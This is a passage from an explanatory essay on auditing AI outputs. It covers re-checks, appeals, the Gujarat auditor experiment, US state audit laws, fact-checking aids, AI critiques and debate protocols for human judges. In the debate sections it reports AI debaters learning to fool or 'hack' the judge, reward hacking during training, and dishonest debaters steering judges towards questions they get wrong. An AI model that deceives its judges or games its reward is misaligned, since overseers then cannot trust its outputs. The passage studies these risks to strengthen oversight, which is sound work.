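If the attacker has to bribe two members of a panel of three, the last figure falls only to 98%. The organizer should therefore re-check every verdict on the most valuable outputs. In the example, this takes about 21 re-checks, one for the valuable output and 20 spread at random over the others. Re-checking everything at the rate the valuable output requires would take 990. But the attacker may know better than the organizer which output is valuable. For example, an answer that looks routine may matter a great deal to a company facing a lawsuit over the same question.

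The chance of detection is also lower than the chance of a re-check. If the 30 plausible wrong answers would fool the re-checkers, a malicious auditor can pass them without risk.

Heavy penalties would hurt honest auditors too. In the invented case, an honest auditor gives 224 wrong verdicts on 1,000 answers. Accurate re-checks of 10% of the answers would find about 22 of them, and fines of £500 each would total about £11,200. Honest auditors would not accept those terms, so the organizer has to reserve large penalties for evidence that honest error cannot explain, such as proof of payment or a record that is much worse for one developer's outputs than for all others. A single bought verdict rarely leaves such evidence, so re-checks protect against it mainly by correcting the verdict in time.

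The re-checks have to come as a surprise, and the auditors should not know who does them. Otherwise an attacker can bribe the re-checker as well.

### Appeals

An appeal lets someone who disputes a verdict ask for a new judgment. It is a good defence against a hostile auditor who rejects a rival's correct answers, because the rival has a strong reason to appeal. It protects much less against wrong answers that pass, since a developer will not appeal those verdicts.

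If only developers can appeal, the audit becomes more lenient. Suppose a single auditor judges the 1,000 answers and rejects 236, of which 180 are correct. The developer appeals every rejection, and a second ordinary auditor decides. This removes 144 false alarms, but the second auditor also passes about 11 of the 56 wrong answers that the first caught, so false passes rise from 44 to 55. If the developer could appeal each rejection up to three times, about 27 of those 56 would pass.

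The organizer can limit this by allowing one appeal per output and giving it to a larger or more expert panel, drawn at random. It helps if the panel doesn't know the first verdict. The organizer can also let other people appeal against a pass, including users and any auditor who voted to reject. In the invented case, if two colleagues outvoted an auditor with the drug database, that auditor could have the answer re-examined. A deposit, refunded after a reasonable appeal, would discourage attackers from flooding the panel with pointless appeals. But nobody will appeal if a wrong answer convinces everybody, or if those who know better are in on the fraud.

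### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on combining several of these measures comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law there requires heavily polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

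The system already had rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

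The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system, and the other got four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
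- In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the re-checkers to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checkers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

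The four changes reduced these false passes by about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more honestly at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of that reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. But some auditors still lied. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

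The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all auditors under the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements has a reason to invent them.

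Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before the scheme specified any penalty for inaccuracy. They may have feared losing future work, but the plant could also no longer choose or pay them, which removed the main reward for lying. In the deterrence condition, random assignment and central payment reduce the gain from lying, so the organizer can deter it with a smaller penalty.

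Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect could fade after two years if re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### When an AI company pays its auditor

An expert audit of an AI system often resembles the old system in Gujarat, because the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The same reforms could work here. Companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would draw the auditors from a list of qualified people, pay them a fixed fee and re-check a random part of their work.

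The Gujarat results do not fully apply to AI audits. An engineer can measure smoke again with the same instruments, but someone re-checking AI outputs may fall for the same persuasive mistake as the first auditor. The package reduces lying and carelessness but has no direct effect on shared error. There are also far fewer qualified AI auditors than conference reviewers, so assigning them at random may lose more expertise than it did in the ICLR data. An auditor may also need months to understand a company's systems, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year at a time.

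#### The laws in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's analysis of the bill before the governor signed it, the developer hires the auditor. The two can have no financial ties apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor also needs technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

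The rule on fees prevents a developer from paying only for a good report. But the developer can still choose another auditor next year, so auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, as they did in Gujarat. Outsiders may also find it hard to check the auditor's work. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although developers must keep it for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards.

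Illinois still goes further than the earlier laws on advanced AI in California and New York. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, those laws require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but do not require an audit.

California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register that the state must set up by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, and they may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie could impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version mentions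 only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor may still hope for one afterwards.

The second law, SB 813, sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems, CIO Dive reports. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the bill became law, describes a new state commission that would set standards for these assessments and procedures for suspending auditors. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements. If lawmakers decided to stop companies from choosing their own auditors, the register could also supply the list of qualified people needed for a random draw.

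The Illinois audit concerns a developer's practices more than its system's individual outputs. According to Skadden, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and has adequate internal controls. A developer could pass while its chatbot still gave wrong medical answers. Anyone organizing an audit of outputs therefore has to arrange random assignment, secret votes and re-checks without waiting for the law to require them.

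## Helping auditors with errors they would all make

Better pay and random assignment don't help auditors catch the 30 plausible wrong answers in the invented medical case, because honest auditors who try hard still approve them. To catch these answers, auditors need something they lack, such as a fact they can look up, an objection that hasn't occurred to them or a colleague who knows more.

AI systems can supply much of this help cheaply. But when every auditor uses the same helper, its mistakes become shared errors too. Suppose a helper lets auditors recognize 20 of the 30 plausible wrong answers but wrongly convinces them all that 15 of the 70 detectable ones are correct. A large panel would then pass 25 wrong answers, compared with 30 without the helper, so most of the benefit would be lost.

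### Splitting an output into steps

A long answer can convince auditors even though one of its claims is false. The organizer can split the answer into separate claims or steps and have auditors judge each one, as the TRUST proposal does with AI reasoning. An auditor who sees only the sentence about a drug's maximum daily dose can look up the dose and is less likely to be swayed by the fluent paragraphs around it.

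Splitting an answer into claims also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose an answer contains ten correct claims, auditors wrongly reject 5% of correct claims, and one rejected claim means the whole answer is rejected. Auditors would then reject 40% of correct answers. To keep that figure to 20%, as in the invented case, they could reject only about 2% of correct claims.

A more serious problem is that a bad output may contain no wrong step. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions to science problems that reach the right answer without the analysis the problem is supposed to test. For example, a model can find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, without making a mistake at any step. When the researchers tried to detect such shortcuts with an AI system that looks for wrong steps, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged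 used one. Similarly, a medical answer about headaches can be entirely true but leave out the symptom that calls for an ambulance. Somebody therefore still has to judge the whole output.

Auditors can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, and that reason may not help them catch the next one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on helping judges measures only whether their final verdict is right. For the paper, experts marked where the errors were in a collection of solutions in medicine, maths, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. The surgery questions alone include more than 2,000 sentences that were each checked individually. An organizer can use such material to plant test items that require auditors to point to the error.

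### Looking things up

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, tested whether online research helps people catch an AI's mistakes. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on surgery, law and Lojban over several weeks. They first estimated which of two answers was right. Then they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right most of the time, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes without a chatbot. Half of them also received six AI-written research questions meant to help them check GPT-4's answer.

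Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the research questions seemed to do slightly worse (72% against 74%). This gap disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, for which the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

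The online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues report that this also happened in the wave with the bonus. Several participants said they concluded the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would have led a layperson towards the right answer. A participant could easily spend 20 minutes confirming the harmless parts of an answer.

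Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main groups, and two scored lower than nearly all of those participants. The comparison is not firm, because the group was so small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Still, an organizer could have one auditor on each panel research the question before seeing the AI's answer, so that at least one opinion does not start from it.

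In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a kind of help that did work. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested nine versions of the help, each showing different parts of this output to about 70 people, and another group worked without it. The main results concern 280 AI-written sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

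Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the fact-checker's own verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was no lower than that of people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

Also showing people the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, had already warned that a rise in average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. An organizer testing a helper therefore has to check the results separately for outputs the helper gets wrong.

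Quotations can also mislead if they all come from the same unreliable page or omit the decisive fact. The physicians who often accepted wrong AI advice when it cited a source saw a conclusion as well as the source, whereas Jain and colleagues' participants had to draw their own conclusions.

As the same pool of people gained practice, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across the full set of sentences. Quotations then no longer improved their results on the difficult ones, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Organizers who introduce an AI helper therefore have to keep comparing its users with auditors who work without it.

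### Showing an AI-written critique

Instead of sources, the organizer can show auditors a list of flaws that an AI system has found in the output. The list can include an error that every auditor would have missed, such as a wrong dose. It can also include flaws that don't exist, and an AI system that searches harder for problems tends to invent more of them. Jain and colleagues report that in 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT found errors better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

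A critic that finds nothing wrong may reassure an auditor who had doubts, but this result tells the auditor less if the critic makes the same mistakes as the system under audit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined high-confidence verdicts from one automated judge that conflicted with the verdicts recorded as correct. In 82 of 83 cases, the median verdict of three large language models repeated the mistake. An organizer who had asked the three models for a second opinion would have received almost no warning. Some of the recorded verdicts may themselves be wrong, however, which would make the models look worse than they are.

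Using critics from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 within panels made from a single model family, and panels that mixed families still did worse than independent judges would have. Better critics may not be enough either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but also produce outputs that are harder to criticize.

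### Presenting arguments for both answers

A critique gives only the case against an output. An auditor can also question the AI system or read its arguments for both possible answers. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people who talked to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

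Recchia and colleagues re-analysed 399 of these conversations, which concerned multiple-choice questions that test factual knowledge. Participants who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. Those who sent none did best. A repeat with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it fails once the model knows everything its auditors know.

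Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the re-analysis does not prove that questioning is useless. In another part of the data, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no clear difference.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer themselves. They gave 192 people four questions each and let them question GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right on exactly three of the four. Half the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. Participants who only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, which was right 75% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, but the experiment found no significant overall benefit from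 them.

The arguments did seem to help when the model's initial answer was wrong. On those questions, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < .001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They found no significant effect in their planned test of whether the arguments helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

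The arguments may have worked partly by making people more sceptical in general. After questioning the model, participants who were not given the arguments raised their odds on its initial answer about fivefold on average, while those who were given them raised their odds only about threefold. The group given the arguments made less accurate final probability estimates overall, because the model was usually right and they trusted it less. In an audit where nine out of ten outputs are correct, the false alarms caused by general scepticism could easily outnumber the false passes it prevents.

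The model started out wrong in 192 cases, and participants rejected its wrong answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed that it contradicted itself or had combined its statements to work out the answer. These methods may fail against a newer model that is consistently wrong.

### Holding a debate between two AI systems

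In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers over several turns, and a human judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including those that every auditor would miss. But each also has a reason to exploit the judge's prejudices, a tactic some researchers call judge hacking.

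In early results, debate helped judges when the debaters were people but not when they were AI systems. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people argued about a story that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing only one person, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When AI systems replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing only one system. The AI systems were worse than people at finding useful evidence in the story and at arguing for the wrong answer.

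In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 507 human judgments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again.

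| What participants did | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted one AI system that argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI systems | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

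The gains from reading a debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The voting figures come from regrouping people in the other debate conditions, not from separate experiments. Discussion after the debate added no measurable further gain, which favours collecting separate votes.

After a debate, 42% of individual participants still had the wrong answer. The debate group had also started with much lower accuracy than the group that heard one side, and with only 80 to 90 people in each group, the difference in final accuracy (57.6% against 48.8%) could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people changed their minds towards the truth after a debate. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

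High confidence was a useful but imperfect sign of accuracy. Of the people who answered a question after reading a debate about it, 61.3% were right. Among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found an advantage for debate when people judged claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, a single AI adviser turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 22.9% of cases, while a debate did so in 8.6%. A single adviser also made these people more confident when they stayed wrong.

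These favourable results are compatible with the disappointing ones from Recchia and colleagues because the studies made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared debate with an adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer and was therefore wrong half the time. In a real audit, the AI system gives the answer it considers best, which may be right 75% or 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which helping human judges in this way beat showing them a leading model's answer. Their own experiments tested only simple aids, not debate over several turns. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the fact-checker argue once for each verdict did no better than people without help.

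Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge does not. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This could explain why AI judges gained less than people. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

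Training a model on the results of debates gives it a further incentive to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that used AI judges. In one, this training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers want. In the other, the training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge.

### Debate when judges err on unknown questions

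A dishonest debater can win by steering the argument towards a question that people get wrong. In May 2025, Irving, of the AI Security Institute, proposed a protocol for cases where judges err on a small share of questions and nobody knows which ones.

He describes the human judge as a function:

*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*

Here *X* is the set of possible questions, *Y* is the set of answers, and Δ*Y* means that *H* gives each answer with some probability, since people do not always answer the same way. An ideal audit would repeatedly break a hard question into smaller ones and ask people the smallest. That would take far too many human judgments, so two AI systems debate instead, and people answer only the few small questions that decide the dispute.

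Asking often enough removes random errors. To avoid a systematic error, the audit would have to find other questions that people answer correctly, which Irving considers a lot to ask. He therefore assumes that when questions are drawn from a distribution μ, *H* is wrong on at most a share ε of them. The debate then has an extra rule:

1. Alice, one AI system, argues that a statement is true, and Bob, the other, tries to refute it.
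2. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate reaches an unmarked question, the judge's answer counts.
4. Whenever it reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

If the judge errs on no more than a share ε of questions, Bob can mark exactly those questions and restore the right answers, so Alice cannot win by exploiting the errors. Bob can also abuse the rule by replacing correct answers. According to Irving, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument that survives a share ε of errors, wherever they occur. He is less sure what holds for debaters with limited computing power.

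Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions, and 40 of them bear on whether a certain dose is safe. If ε is 0.1%, Bob can replace ten answers, and Alice can still win if the argument needs only a majority of the 40. If ε is 1%, Bob can replace 100 answers, including all 40, and Alice loses even if the dose is safe. The protocol therefore prevents false passes but causes false alarms, which increase quickly with ε.

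Bob cannot write down a rule for every possible question, so Irving suggests using a copy of Bob instead. The organizer saves this copy, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the statement. The organizer can ask Cliff whether it would reject a given question, and resets it after each reply so that earlier questions do not influence it. Before the debate, the organizer draws questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many. Bob can then replace the judge's answers only on questions that Cliff rejects. However, Cliff may have to foresee much of the debate, and Irving does not have a full solution to this problem.

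The choice of μ also matters because people may be reliable on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange ones. Nearly all the questions raised in debates could then be among the small share that people get wrong. The organizer can observe which questions debaters raise, but still has to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, objected that no experiment can establish ε if many of the questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers. If μ is known, which he concedes is hard, comparing those answers with ordinary ones gives some idea of ε. This is a re-audit, so it misses errors the better team also makes.

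Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the AI systems stop making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted this "isn't amazing". It gives the organizer as much protection as the work allows, but no evidence that the judges' real error rate is below the chosen ε.

Dai also doubted that many true statements could survive the protocol. If the dispute is whether a particular computer program ever stops, the relevant questions are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could replace every relevant answer, as in the example with the 40 questions about a dose.

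### Passing hard cases to specialists

An organizer who cannot afford a specialist for every output can reserve specialists for the hard ones. Jain and colleagues tested a similar division of labour between an AI system and ordinary people. Their AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences and was right on 87.7%. Its confidence in a verdict was the share of up to 50 attempts that agreed on it. The researchers then took the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence and replaced the AI's verdicts with the majority vote of several people. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when those people also saw search results and quotations.

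This approach finds only the mistakes the AI system is unsure about. The reported percentages imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed. Disagreement among the auditors is no better as a signal, because the auditors in the invented case never disagreed about the 30 plausible wrong answers.

Whatever method is used to decide which answers a specialist reviews must therefore not make the auditors' mistakes. Suppose an AI checker flags answers for a specialist who judges 90% of them correctly. A checker with different knowledge might flag 20 of the 30 plausible wrong answers and 97 of the other 970. The specialist would then review 117 answers and catch 18 of the 30. If the checker shared the audited system's mistakes and flagged only three of the 30, along with the same 97 others, the specialist would review 100 answers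 and catch about three. The organizer can also send the specialist every answer of a risky type, such as those that recommend a dose, and a random sample of the rest.

Specialists can also fall for a persuasive answer, as the experienced radiologists did when they saw wrong suggestions. To reduce this risk, the organizer can ask the specialist to answer the medical question before reading the AI's answer or the other auditors' verdicts, much as Verily's physicians did.
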